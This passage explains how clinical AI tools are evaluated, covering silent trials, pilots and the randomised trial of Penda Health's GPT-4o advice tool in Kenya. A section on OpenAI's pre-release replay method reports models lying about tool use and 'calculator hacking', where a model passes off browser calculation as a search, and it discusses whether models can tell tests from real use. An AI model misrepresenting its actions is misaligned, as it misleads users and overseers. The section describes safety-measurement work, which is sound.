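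In all three hospitals, models performed worse live than on stored data, and the size of the drop was hard to predict. Hospitals that find no drop may be less likely to publish, so these cases can't be used to estimate how often models fail. They do support the advice from Corbin and colleagues that a hospital should use the silent score to make its final decision about whether to switch a model on or abandon it.

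### What silent trials measure and neglect

Silent trials can test more than accuracy. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* lists checks on whether the inputs arrive reliably, the answer comes quickly enough, and the number of alerts would be practical. The clinics could count how many warnings each clinician would have seen in a day, then choose a cut-off that keeps the number manageable before anyone learns to ignore the warnings. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, add data security, fairness to local patient groups and the views of patients.

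The Toronto team found that people without training could get a prediction from the program in less than a minute. The team also sent families a questionnaire after their visits. Of 44 respondents, 77% said they most wanted to know whether their child would need surgery, which is the question the model addresses. About two-thirds supported the use of AI in their child's care. The others worried that it would replace contact with the doctor, or felt they knew too little about it. The survey was small and used an unvalidated questionnaire, but it gave the hospital a list of things to explain to families before any live trial.

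Most silent trials stop at the technical measures. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (Tikhomirov et al., 2026) included 75 of the 891 articles found in a search for trials published between 2015 and 2025. Nearly all reported the AUC or similar statistics. Far fewer reported checking the model's output against what was actually wrong with the patients in that setting, and these checks varied widely in thoroughness. The researchers running the trials also paid relatively little attention to how staff would use the system or to involving the people it affects, and they used different names for this kind of test.

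Failing to check results against clinical truth is a more serious omission than neglecting users, since there are no users to observe when the model's output is hidden. Calculating an AUC requires an outcome to compare with the model's predictions, and researchers often use whatever the record contains, such as a billing code or the decision of the doctor on duty. If the record is wrong, the model scores better for repeating the mistake than for getting the case right.

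Silent trials still had no formal guidelines in February 2026, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026). Project CANAIRI, an international group, is preparing guidance. Its leader, Melissa McCradden, would like silent trials to be mandatory before hospitals adopt an AI tool. McCradden also co-wrote the Toronto paper and the review, so the case for the method comes largely from people who have worked on it for years. A requirement would probably catch gross failures like the one in Toronto. But if the rules required only an AUC, hospitals could comply by running the kind of trial that the review criticises.

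### What hidden output cannot show

A silent trial can't measure how a system affects patients, because nobody acts on the system's output. *High Time for Pathology AI*, an article on software that reads tissue samples, argues that a silent trial can show that the software is fast and reliable, but not that pathologists would have less work or finish their reports sooner. They might spend the time they saved on checking the software.

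A silent trial can at least set an upper limit on some of the benefits. Suppose the clinics' doctors reviewed 1,000 visits and found treatment errors in 150, of which the hidden tool had correctly flagged 90. The treating clinicians didn't see those warnings, so showing them could have prevented at most 90 errors. If clinicians heeded one useful warning in five, 18 errors would have been prevented. If even the upper limit is too low to justify the tool's price, the clinics can stop after the silent trial.

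The reviewers can't put a similar upper limit on harm. They can count the wrong warnings, but they can't tell how many clinicians would have changed a correct prescription because of one, or how many would have become less careful because they expected the tool to catch their mistakes.

The silent period, when staff cannot see the system's output, may be a hospital's best chance to measure accuracy cleanly. Once staff respond to warnings, they change the outcomes researchers need for that measurement. If a warning leads a nurse to treat a patient early and the patient stays well, the warning looks like a false alarm. The Stanford models, which were meant to discourage blood tests with predictable results, had a related problem. If they succeeded, the most predictable tests would never be done, and nobody could check those predictions. But hiding the output leaves researchers with a dilemma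 about whether to tell staff when a warning looks both urgent and right.

### Replaying past conversations

A chatbot developer can't easily copy the hospital's method, because a new model's answers affect what the user types next. The nearest equivalent is to run the unreleased model on conversations people have already had with its predecessor. OpenAI first tried this as an extra safety check for GPT-5.4, and *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, later described and tested the method.

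The researchers randomly sample recent conversations from users who allow OpenAI to use their data for improving models, and remove identifying details. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and have the new model write the next reply. An automated audit searches the replies for new kinds of bad behaviour. Another model labels each reply for known kinds, such as disallowed sexual content or lying about using a tool, and the researchers use the share of bad replies to forecast the rate after release. Once the model is public, they label real traffic in the same way and compare the results with the forecast.

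This last step makes the method valuable, because few safety tests produce a number that anyone can later prove wrong. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4, they fixed forecasts for 20 kinds of bad behaviour before looking at the real rates, although they had updated their method after the model's release. Across several releases, the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would have been 15 or about 7.

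They compared the forecasts with two simpler methods. One was OpenAI's existing test, a collection of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. For kinds of disallowed content whose rate changed by at least half, replay predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases. The difficult prompts did so in 7, about as many as random guessing would. The other method was to assume that the new model would behave exactly like the old one. Over all 20 kinds of behaviour in GPT-5.4, the replay forecasts were no more accurate than this assumption. The forecasts were more accurate in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate changed substantially, but a developer doesn't know beforehand which cases those will be.

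The worst forecast was for what OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents the result as a search. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the large errors arose because the replay did not run the model exactly as the live product did. The fault resembles the one in Toronto, where the files around the model had changed but the model had not. The researchers say they have since fixed part of the problem.

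Replay makes models less likely to suspect they are being tested. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into tests and real use, it classed 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of replayed ones, and 99% to 100% of traditional evaluations as tests. The sorting often depended on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions, which real users seldom ask.

The method has three gaps that matter for a release decision:

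- It misses rare events. OpenAI puts the limit in its experiments at about 1 in 200,000 messages, so a disaster that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably not appear. Developers still need people who deliberately try to provoke such failures.
- It tests one reply. The user's earlier messages were responses to the old model, and nobody answers the new one. The breakdown that Bean and colleagues observed, in which people left out symptoms and then discarded good advice, would be invisible.
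- It depends on private data. OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally can't see real conversations. With WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, which is still good enough for a rough independent check.

Systems that act through other software are harder to replay. A coding agent may run hundreds of commands, and letting an unreleased one run them on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues had a language model imitate the computer's responses. Another model could usually tell the imitation from a real session when the imitating model had no extra information. It could do no better than guess once the imitating model had the original session, a copy of the code, examples of past responses and read-only access to network services. However, this comparison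 tested whether the sessions looked real, and an imitation that looks real can still respond wrongly to an unusual command.

OpenAI now uses replay in its safety reports. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecast that the share of replies with disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07%, and OpenAI judged that this did not materially change the overall risk. The card also states that the forecasts for the previous model, GPT-5.5, could not be fairly checked because the method had since changed. A forecast that nobody can check is no better than an ordinary test score. Developers could avoid this problem by keeping the old method running until they have compared its forecasts with the results.

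### What pilots find

A pilot can show early on whether staff find the output useful. At Great Ormond Street, the researchers also tried a tool that showed doctors in intensive care three similar past patients for each new one. In 25 cases, the doctors rated its usefulness at 4.2 out of 10 on the day of admission and 4.4 two weeks later. These ratings took little effort to collect, and they suggest that doctors may not open the tool, though they don't prove that it was useless.

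An older pilot is still the standard example of a good model in a difficult setting. It tested a Google system that detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, in photographs of the retina. Emma Beede and colleagues watched nurses use the system in 11 clinics in Thailand and published their findings in 2020 as *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*. Many clinics had no room dark enough for good photographs, and the system rejected about a fifth of the images as too unclear to assess. Under the study's rules, a patient whose photograph was rejected had to see a specialist elsewhere, which could mean a long journey and a day off work for someone with healthy eyes. Some nurses discouraged patients from taking part for this reason.

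Rejecting blurred images is sensible if the only aim is to avoid wrong diagnoses, and a benchmark of clear images would not have penalised it. A silent trial in the same clinics would have shown how many photographs the system rejected, but not the wasted journeys or the nurses' reluctance, because staff would not have seen the system's output or sent patients elsewhere in response.

The first version of a tool in Kenya shows the same division. In 2024, Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, added a button to its patient records that let clinicians send their notes, without identifying details, to GPT-4o and receive written advice. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) later had a panel of Kenyan doctors review 1,469 visits from July to September 2024 in which clinicians had asked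 for full advice.

This was closer in scale to a deployment than to a pilot. The tool was available in 16 clinics, and clinicians used it in 36,670 visits over the three months, or 47% of the total. The review began only in 2025, after any faults it found had already reached patients. A small pilot with a prompt review would have limited how many patients those faults reached.

The doctors judged that the advice agreed with local guidelines in 99% of visits, but that in 115 visits, or 7.8%, it included something potentially harmful. They rated 37 of these as major concerns, and 10 of those ratings came from one reviewer. Follow-up found no patients harmed as a result. Some of the errors came from a lack of local knowledge. The model read "FGC", which the clinicians used for "fair general condition", as female genital circumcision. It also flagged an oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, which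 is normal at Nairobi's altitude. It sometimes recommended tests or drugs that the clinics didn't have.

Penda could have found all of these errors in a silent trial, by running the model on a few hundred visits and paying doctors to read the results, but that would not have shown what clinicians would do with the advice. After reading it, they changed nothing in their notes in 62% of visits, made minor changes in 24%, and made major changes in 13%. Many notes could have been improved, since the reviewers had safety concerns about the clinicians' original notes in 37% of visits. In 362 visits, the tool offered helpful guidance about a risk and the clinician did not act on it. A parallel study at Penda suggests this was partly because clinicians lost confidence in the tool after it gave advice that didn't fit their clinics.

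Agweyu and colleagues report that clinicians followed 58% of the harmful advice but only 22% of the helpful advice, and conclude that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful guidance. But the two figures were measured differently. Helpful advice counted as followed only if the clinician changed the plan and so reduced a risk, while harmful advice counted if it matched the final notes. When the researchers looked again at the harmful cases rated as major, they found that in most of them the tool had failed to flag a mistake, for example by endorsing a wrong treatment the clinician had already chosen. A clinician who then changed nothing would be counted as having followed harmful advice. Some of the difference between the two figures may therefore reflect a tendency to leave the notes unchanged rather than a preference for bad suggestions.

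The study also had no comparison group, so it can't show whether patients were better or worse off with the tool. Clinicians may have clicked the button mainly when a case was difficult. The tool helped to remove all or part of a risk in 118 visits, and the final notes reflected its potentially harmful advice in 67, but these counts give only a rough balance of benefit and harm.

Penda redesigned the tool before testing it in a randomised trial in 2025. The new version checked the notes automatically at several points in the visit, rather than waiting for a click, and showed a green, yellow or red signal. The clinician had to read a red warning before continuing. These changes deal with advice that clinicians never requested or never read, but they do not in themselves make the advice more accurate, and a wrong warning does more damage if it is harder to ignore.

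## How is a controlled field trial designed?

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports the randomised trial of Penda's redesigned tool. The trial involved 9,691 patients and 103 clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma and see patients without a doctor, at Penda's 16 Kenyan clinics. Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients whose officer had the tool and 2.0% of those whose officer did not. After statistical adjustment, the odds ratio for failure with the tool was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The trial's design explains why the raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool but the adjusted odds were lower.

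### The question and the comparison

Unlike a silent trial, a field trial measures what changes when people have the tool. Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues (2025), in *AI as an intervention*, describe this as a causal question with two links. The tool has to change what clinicians do, and those changes have to improve patients' health. An accurate tool can fail at either link, because the clinician may already have chosen the right treatment, or the patient may recover just as quickly without the treatment the tool prompts.

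Researchers should settle the question before they see any results, or they may choose whichever outcome looks best. PATH, the global health nonprofit that sponsored the Kenyan trial, published the protocol the month before the first patient joined. According to PATH's *Large Language Model-Assisted Clinicians versus Unassisted Clinicians in Clinical Decision Making* (2025), the trial aimed to find out whether the tool would reduce the number of patients who had to come back with unresolved problems or needed emergency care. The main outcome, treatment failure within 14 days, covered both, as well as safety events such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or a death.

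A trial measures a tool's effect relative to the conditions in the control group. All the officers used the same patient records software, and the researchers switched the tool off for half of them, so any difference between the groups would be due to the tool and not the software. The officers without the tool provided Penda's ordinary care, which includes regular audits, peer review and feedback on performance. In a clinic without these checks, there might be more mistakes for the tool to catch.

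Officers in the tool group could ignore the advice, and the researchers counted their patients in that group either way. This *intention-to-treat* analysis estimates the effect of giving officers the tool, which is what a health system needs to know before buying one. It does not estimate how well the advice works when officers follow it. Comparing patients whose officers followed the advice with those whose officers ignored it would not show this either, because officers may follow advice more readily in some kinds of cases than in others.

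### What to randomise

The simplest design randomises patients, so chance decides at each visit whether the officer sees the warnings. This risks *contamination*, in which the comparison group is exposed to what the trial is testing. An officer who has read twenty warnings about unchecked blood pressure will probably check the next patient's, whether or not a warning appears. Agweyu and colleagues did not think officers could switch back and forth without carrying over what they had learned, so they randomised the officers instead. Each officer stayed in one group, or *arm*, throughout, and each officer's patients formed a *cluster*, a group that enters one arm as a whole.

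Officers in the same clinic can still learn from each other. Randomising whole clinics reduces that risk. *TIMCI*, a project that gives primary care staff decision-support software and devices for measuring blood oxygen, did this in India, according to its study protocol. However, a trial of 16 clinics would have only eight in each arm, and one unusual clinic could distort the result. *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* (Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge, 2015) advises against trials with few clusters (here, clinics) for this reason, and because many methods of analysis work poorly with them.

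In a *stepped-wedge* trial, every site starts without the tool, and the sites then receive it in a random order. Penda could have introduced the tool at two clinics a month until all 16 had it. This design suits an organisation that intends to give every site the tool, or that can train staff at only a few sites at a time. But most of the visits with the tool happen late in the trial. If a malaria season or a change of staff falls in those months, the researchers need a statistical model to separate its effect from the tool's. Sites of unequal size are less of a problem, at least for outcomes measured on a continuous scale, according to *An imbalance in cluster sizes does not lead to notable loss*.

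Researchers can also compare each worker's decisions before and after help from the system. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) did this at two outpatient clinics in Nigeria in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery*. Health workers drafted a care plan for each patient, received feedback from a language model, and could then revise the plan. Clinic doctors assessed the plans without knowing which were written before the feedback and which after. Since both plans come from the same worker and concern the same patient, differences between patients or workers can't explain the result. But each patient can receive only one treatment, so the design can't compare how patients recover under the two plans. Workers who know that feedback is coming may also put less care into the first draft, which would make the tool look more useful than it is.

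| Design | What chance decides | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | Whether the tool is on for a visit | Most information per patient | Officers carry lessons from one visit to the next |
| Officers | Which officers have the tool | Less contamination | Patients of one officer are alike, so each adds less |
| Clinics | Which clinics have the tool | Least contamination | Few clusters |
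| Stepped wedge | When each clinic gets the tool | Every clinic gets it | Changes over time can look like effects of the tool |
| Same worker, both ways | Nothing about who gets the tool | Each patient serves as their own comparison | Compares plans, not recoveries |

### How many patients?

A trial's *power* is the probability that it will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Agweyu and colleagues wanted 80% power to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%. Rutterford and colleagues give the standard formula for the number of patients needed in each arm:

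patients per arm = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [P₁(1 − P₁) + P₂(1 − P₂)] ÷ (P₁ − P₂)² × design effect

P₁ and P₂ are the failure rates without and with the tool. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%. With rates of 2% and 1%, the formula gives about 2,300 patients per arm before the last term is applied. The researchers assumed a design effect of 1.5 and expected to lose track of 10% of patients, which raises the total for both arms to about 7,700, and they set a target of 9,000.

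The *design effect* is the price of randomising clusters. One officer's patients resemble each other because they share the officer's habits, and often a neighbourhood too. The *intracluster correlation coefficient*, or ICC, measures this resemblance as the share of all variation in the outcome that comes from differences between clusters. If it is 0, each patient provides independent information. If it is 1, all of an officer's patients have the same outcome, and 91 of them reveal no more than one would. With m patients per cluster:

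design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

The final analysis included 9,347 patients, or about 91 per officer. If the ICC is 0.01, the design effect is 1 + 90 × 0.01 = 1.9. Dividing 9,347 by 1.9 gives about 4,900, so the trial would be as informative as one that randomised 4,900 patients individually.

Even an ICC of 0.01 matters when the event is rare. If the average failure rate is 2%, it means that officers' underlying rates have a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points, so some officers would have almost no failures and others would have twice the average.

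The 0.01 is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. *Clustering of continuous and binary outcomes at the general practice level* (Stuart, Becque and colleagues, 2020) reports ICCs from 17 primary care trials run by one British university. For whether patients came back with new or worsening symptoms, the median ICC was 0.01, but the middle half of the values ran from 0.00 to 0.07. An ICC of 0.07 would reduce the Kenyan trial to the equivalent of about 1,300 patients. That figure is probably too low, because the paper calculates ICCs for yes-or-no outcomes on a scale that gives higher values for rare events than the scale used in the formula.

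The planners assumed a design effect of 1.5, which corresponds to an intracluster correlation coefficient (ICC) of about 0.006. Their assumption appears to have been close, because the published confidence interval is about 1.2 times as wide as it would be if all patients were treated as independent. That ratio corresponds to a design effect of roughly 1.4, which makes the trial about as precise as one with 6,600 independent patients.

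The formula also assumes that every officer sees the same number of patients. *Cluster randomized trials utilizing primary care electronic health records* reports that the standard deviation of practice size was a little over half the mean in two British trials. If patient numbers varied as much among the Kenyan officers, an adjustment that Rutterford and colleagues describe would raise the design effect from 1.9 to 2.2 and lower the 4,900 to about 4,300.

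Clustering also limits what a longer trial can achieve. At an ICC of 0.01, one officer's patients can never provide more information than 100 independent patients would, however many the officer sees. Running the trial twice as long with the same officers would have doubled the number of patients but raised the equivalent number of independent patients only from 4,900 to about 6,700. Recruiting twice as many officers instead would have raised it to about 9,800.

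By the same arithmetic, if the ICC between clinics were also 0.01, randomising the 16 clinics would have left the equivalent of about 1,400 patients, while randomising patients would have kept nearly all 9,347. But if patients were randomised and a share c of the tool's benefit also reached the comparison group, the measured difference would shrink to 1 − c of its true size, and the trial would need 1 ÷ (1 − c)² times as many patients to detect it. When c is 27%, this factor is 1.9, the same as the design effect. Randomising patients would therefore have given the trial more power unless more than about a quarter of the benefit reached the comparison group.

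Bias matters as well as power. Leakage makes the tool look less useful than it is, and adding patients does not correct that. Clustering makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it. Randomizing by officer was reasonable, since nobody knew beforehand how large the leakage would be.

Clustering increases the required sample size more for outcomes that clinicians control directly. *Interpractice variability in antibiotic prescribing for acute respiratory tract infections*, a study of early-career doctors in Australia, found ICCs for prescribing between 0.02 and 0.08, depending on how much the analysis adjusted for. With 91 patients per officer, an ICC of 0.08 gives a design effect of 8.2. A trial may therefore need more officers to measure prescriptions than to measure recoveries.

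### Blinding and duration

The officers knew whether they had the tool, but the patients did not, and neither did the research assistants who phoned them 3 and 14 days after the visit. A panel of six Kenyan family doctors then decided which reported problems counted as treatment failures. Two of them judged each case independently from a summary that did not show whether the officer had the tool, and a third decided if they disagreed. Hiding this matters because some of the outcomes, such as whether a prescription was inappropriate, are matters of opinion, and a doctor who believed in the tool might judge its users more leniently.

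Even when assessors are blinded, officers may behave differently because they know which arm they are in. Those without the tool may have taken extra care, and those with it may have relaxed because they expected a warning. Officers would also relax in ordinary use, so a trial should include that effect, but the extra care would disappear when the trial ended.

Recruitment took 12 weeks, from April to July 2025. A short trial is cheaper and leaves less time for staff or software to change, but it can end before people have learned to use the tool. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) found in an earlier quality-improvement study at Penda that the effect grew after an induction period. Fourteen days of follow-up are enough to notice an infection that the officer treated wrongly, but too few to see the consequences of untreated high blood pressure.

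Researchers should also decide in advance when the trial will end. Extending a trial because the result is nearly significant makes a false positive more likely, unless the analysis accounts for the extra look at the data. Agweyu and colleagues stopped at the planned size. After the first results, they and their partners considered continuing but decided against it because of the cost and effort.

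### Contamination and deviations

In a working clinic, patients don't always see the officer the trial assigned them to. Of the 10,591 eligible patients who agreed to take part, Agweyu and colleagues excluded 889 before the comparison: 570 had seen officers who had not consented to join the trial, 306 had seen officers from both arms, and 13 had no matching patient record. The researchers later excluded another 254 who had seen more than one officer from the same arm. Together, these exclusions removed about 11% of the patients because their visits or records did not fit the trial's plan. A further 11 patients withdrew, and the researchers could not reach another 90.

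These exclusions don't fit well with the label "intention-to-treat", since such an analysis normally keeps every patient in the assigned arm. Leaving out patients who saw officers from both arms is understandable, but it may bias the result. If a red warning prompted an officer to call in a colleague from the comparison arm, the most difficult cases would be excluded from the tool arm. The paper also reports a "per-protocol" analysis, which is meant to show whether departures from the plan affected the result. It gives the same odds ratio, but it differs from the main analysis by only 33 patients, all in the comparison arm, and still leaves out everyone excluded earlier.

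The researchers lost contact with 61 patients in the tool arm and 29 in the comparison arm. This imbalance probably matters little, because even if treatment had failed in one in ten of these patients, that would add about six failures to the 102 in the tool arm and three to the 94 in the comparison arm.

Contamination took several forms. A software error briefly gave some officers in the comparison arm access to the tool, but it affected only 45 visits, too few to matter. Officers consulted in separate rooms and needed their own login to see the advice, but they worked in the same buildings and could discuss cases. Some had probably also learned from the tool's first version before the trial began. Anything that officers in the comparison arm had learned from the tool would make the two arms more alike and hide part of its benefit.

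### Why the two odds ratios disagree

The crude odds ratio uses only the totals. Treatment failed in 102 patients with the tool and succeeded in 4,591, compared with 94 and 4,560 without it. Dividing 102/4,591 by 94/4,560 gives 1.08, or slightly higher odds of failure with the tool. The adjusted ratio is 0.77, or lower odds. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reported "a 23% decrease in treatment failures", which comes from the adjusted ratio, although the proportion of patients whose treatment failed did not fall.

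A reversal like this can occur when the arms are spread unevenly over clinics with different failure rates. In the following invented example, the tool cuts failures by a quarter in both clinics:

| | Failures with the tool | Failures without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 48 of 1,600 (3.0%) | 16 of 400 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B | 6 of 400 (1.5%) | 32 of 1,600 (2.0%) |
| Both clinics | 54 of 2,000 (2.7%) | 48 of 2,000 (2.4%) |

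The tool looks harmful in the totals because most of the patients who had it attended the clinic with more failures. Comparing patients within each clinic removes the distortion.

The Kenyan trial was uneven in this way. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without. At Pipeline the numbers were 90 and 585, and at Kawangware they were 329 and 24. The statistician randomised officers in blocks of four, six or eight, which kept the number of officers in each arm nearly equal, but the paper does not mention balancing the arms within each clinic. The patients' ages and diagnoses were similar in both arms, so they are unlikely to explain the reversal.

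Differences between clinics could fully explain the gap between 1.08 and 0.77 only if their failure rates differed a lot. Eight clinics each had a larger share of the tool arm's patients than of the comparison arm's. Together they saw 70% of the tool arm's patients and 32% of the comparison arm's. If each group of eight had a single underlying failure rate, the rate in these clinics would have to be about 2.6 times the rate in the other eight to produce the gap. This is possible, because the clinics serve different neighbourhoods, but it is a large difference within one well-run network.

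Part of the gap may come from how much each officer counts. In the crude ratio, an officer with 300 patients counts ten times as much as one with 30. The adjusted analysis used a *mixed-effects model*, which gives each clinic and each officer their own baseline failure rate and brings the officers' weights closer together. The model can't compare an officer's patients with and without the tool, because officers, unlike clinics, worked in only one arm.

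Kahan, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Estimands in cluster-randomized trials*, show how much weighting can matter. In their made-up trial, a treatment improves a score by 5 points in three clusters of 10 people and by 1 point in three clusters of 100. The average benefit is 1.4 points per person but 3 points per cluster. Both averages are correct because they measure different things. A mixed model gives a figure between the two, and Kahan and colleagues warn that it can be a biased estimate of either. For odds ratios, this can happen even if the treatment works equally well everywhere, as long as large and small clusters have different failure rates.

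The choice of analysis method can decide whether a trial counts as a success. *Demystifying estimands in cluster-randomised trials* analysed one trial in several ways and obtained odds ratios from 1.38 (not statistically significant) to 1.83 (statistically significant).

The adjusted ratio is still the better guide to the Kenyan result, because the crude one partly reflects differences between the Zimmerman and Pipeline clinics. The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics also favoured the tool, but they are not independent, since the model that produced them pulls each one towards the average of all clinics. Also adjusting for patients' characteristics and officers' experience changed the odds ratio only slightly, to 0.72 (0.50 to 1.03).

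But the correction is large for the amount of data behind it. Moving from 1.08 to 0.77 implies that, without the tool, the odds of failure would have been about 40% higher in the tool arm than in the comparison arm. That estimate is based on 196 failures among 103 officers, fewer than two each. A benefit is therefore plausible, but its size is much less certain than the 23% figure suggests. An analysis that compared officers within the same clinic and gave every patient equal weight would be a useful check. A future trial could avoid most of the problem by randomising officers separately within each clinic, a form of the *stratification* that Rutterford and colleagues describe.

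### What the result rules out

The confidence interval includes 1, so the trial did not show whether the tool works. The lower limit of 0.55 corresponds to a reduction of about 45%, so the trial narrowly rules out the halving of treatment failures that it was designed to detect. A reduction of a third is still compatible with the data. In absolute terms, Agweyu and colleagues estimate an effect between 13 fewer failures and 1 more per 1,000 patients.

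The reassuring end of that range depends on the adjustment. With a design effect of 1.9, the crude odds ratio of 1.08 would have an interval from about 0.7 to 1.6, which would include a substantial increase in failures. The paper's abstract describes the tool as "safe", but its discussion includes the more careful warning that a lack of difference does not prove equal safety.

Agweyu and colleagues planned for a failure rate of 2% without the tool, and the trial found 2.0%, yet they attribute the limited precision to a lower rate than they had expected. Their weaker assumption was that optional advice from the tool would halve treatment failures. Under the same assumptions about clustering and lost patients, detecting a fall from 2% to 1.5% would take about 36,000 patients, nearly four times as many as the trial had.

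The tool may have had less benefit because officers could ignore its advice. The expert panel reviewed 1,000 red warnings, the most serious kind, and judged 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. If the tool prevented 30% of treatment failures when officers followed it fully and none otherwise, and they followed it fully for a fifth of all patients, failures would fall by only 6% overall, which this trial could not have detected. The result therefore reflects how officers used the tool more than the quality of its advice.

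Rare harms are even harder to study. Seventeen patients in the comparison arm and 14 in the tool arm died or went to hospital, and the reviewers did not attribute any of these events to the tool. Even with no attributed events among 4,693 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,600. According to Agweyu and colleagues, detecting a modest difference in deaths and hospital stays would take more than 100,000 patients. Bilal Mateen, a co-author and PATH's chief AI officer, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to find a meaningful difference. That would require about 1,500 clinical officers seeing 91 patients each, far more officers than Penda's 16 clinics employ.

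## Which outcomes should a trial measure?

If a trial would need 1,500 clinical officers to compare rare harms, researchers have to measure something more common. They often choose a *proxy outcome*, an easily measured substitute for the result that matters, such as an expert's rating of the notes instead of the patient's recovery. This can greatly reduce the number of patients needed. Suppose the outpatient clinics expect their warning tool to cut treatment errors from 15% to 10% of visits, and treatment failures by the same proportion, from 2% to 1.3%. Using the formula in the previous section, they would need about 700 patients per arm to detect the fall in errors and about 5,800 to detect the fall in failures, before allowing for clustering. But the smaller trial is useful only if reducing the errors that experts find in the notes also reduces treatment failures.

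### One tool, several verdicts

In the Nigerian study, Abaluck and colleagues judged the same feedback from o1-mini, an OpenAI model from September 2024, in several ways. The health workers, who hold a three-year diploma, examined patients and wrote plans but did not treat anyone. A clinic physician then started afresh with each patient, wrote a separate plan and provided the treatment. Research staff offered patients with relevant symptoms laboratory tests for malaria, anaemia and urinary tract infection. They withheld the results until after the visit so as not to influence which tests the physician ordered.

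Abaluck (2025) registered the main outcomes of *Can Feedback from a Large Language Model Improve Health Care Quality?* before the study began. Physicians made a blinded comparison of the health worker's first and revised plans after meeting the patients, so they could notice a symptom that the health worker had overlooked, which nobody can do from the health worker's notes alone. Three academic doctors later reviewed the written records of 59 patients.

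| Who or what judged | Basis | Result with the feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Health workers | Their own visits | Feedback helped them give better care in 95% of visits |
| Academic doctors | Records of 59 selected patients | Plans with an error fell by 16 points, from 63% |
| Clinic physicians | The same 59 patients, whom they had examined | Fell by 4 points, from 93% (not significant) |
| Clinic physicians | All patients whose plans they saw in random order | Fell by 1 point, from 64% (not significant) |
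| Laboratory tests | Malaria, anaemia and urinary tract infection | No significant change in wrong treatment |

The physicians' ratings give a fairly precise estimate for the full group. The confidence interval runs from a fall of about 4 points to a rise of about 2, so a large improvement is unlikely, even though nearly two-thirds of the original plans contained an error. The physicians found that the share of plans lacking a needed drug fell slightly, from 38% to 36%, while the number of tests they considered useless rose slightly, from 8 to 10 per 100 patients.

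The laboratory results were mixed too. After the feedback, health workers dropped 30 malaria tests that would have been negative and one that would have been positive. They added 27 anaemia tests, which found one case, and 15 urine tests, which found one infection. A urine test costs about 50 cents, so finding one infection in 15 tests may be worth the money. The added anaemia tests found cases at a lower rate than broad screening, which found anaemia in about 11% of the adults in the analysis.

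High blood pressure seems to explain much of the disagreement between the two groups of doctors. The feedback prompted health workers to do more about it, and the academic doctors valued this more than the clinic physicians did. The academic doctors, who had more training, may have understood the long-term risks better, while the clinic physicians may have realised that a particular patient had a more urgent problem or would not keep taking the tablets. We can't tell from the study which group was right. With 59 patients, even the 12-point difference between their estimates could be due to chance, though the two groups disagreed more clearly about which plan would do less harm.

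The clinic physicians were also an imperfect standard. They ordered no test for about nine in ten of the patients who were anaemic according to laboratory results, so a plan that moves closer to the physician's is not always better. In the World Bank version of the paper, Abaluck and colleagues conclude that such support is "not yet a public health priority" in poorer countries. That is a reasonable reading of this tool's results, but two clinics and a 2024 model are a narrow basis for judging the whole approach.

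The health workers' enthusiasm is the weakest evidence of the four. They reported an error by the tool in only 0.5% of visits, yet 56% of them said in a final survey that it sometimes made errors. They may have reported so few errors because each report required them to fill in an explanation.

### Fewer errors, similar recoveries

Penda's two studies in Kenya show a similar split. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the first, a quality-improvement study of 39,849 visits that took place just before the randomised trial. Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. A panel of 108 physicians read the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In the main study period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors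 (95% confidence interval for treatment 7% to 18%).

The randomised trial by Agweyu and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant difference in treatment failure. Both results can be true. The figures from Korom and colleagues imply that the panel saw a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool, whereas treatment failed in only 2% of patients in the later trial. Most of these errors evidently cause no failure within 14 days, partly because many illnesses pass whatever the clinician prescribes. If failures also fell by 13%, the rate would drop from 2% to 1.74%. Detecting that drop would take about 140,000 patients under the trial's assumptions about clustering and patients lost to follow-up.

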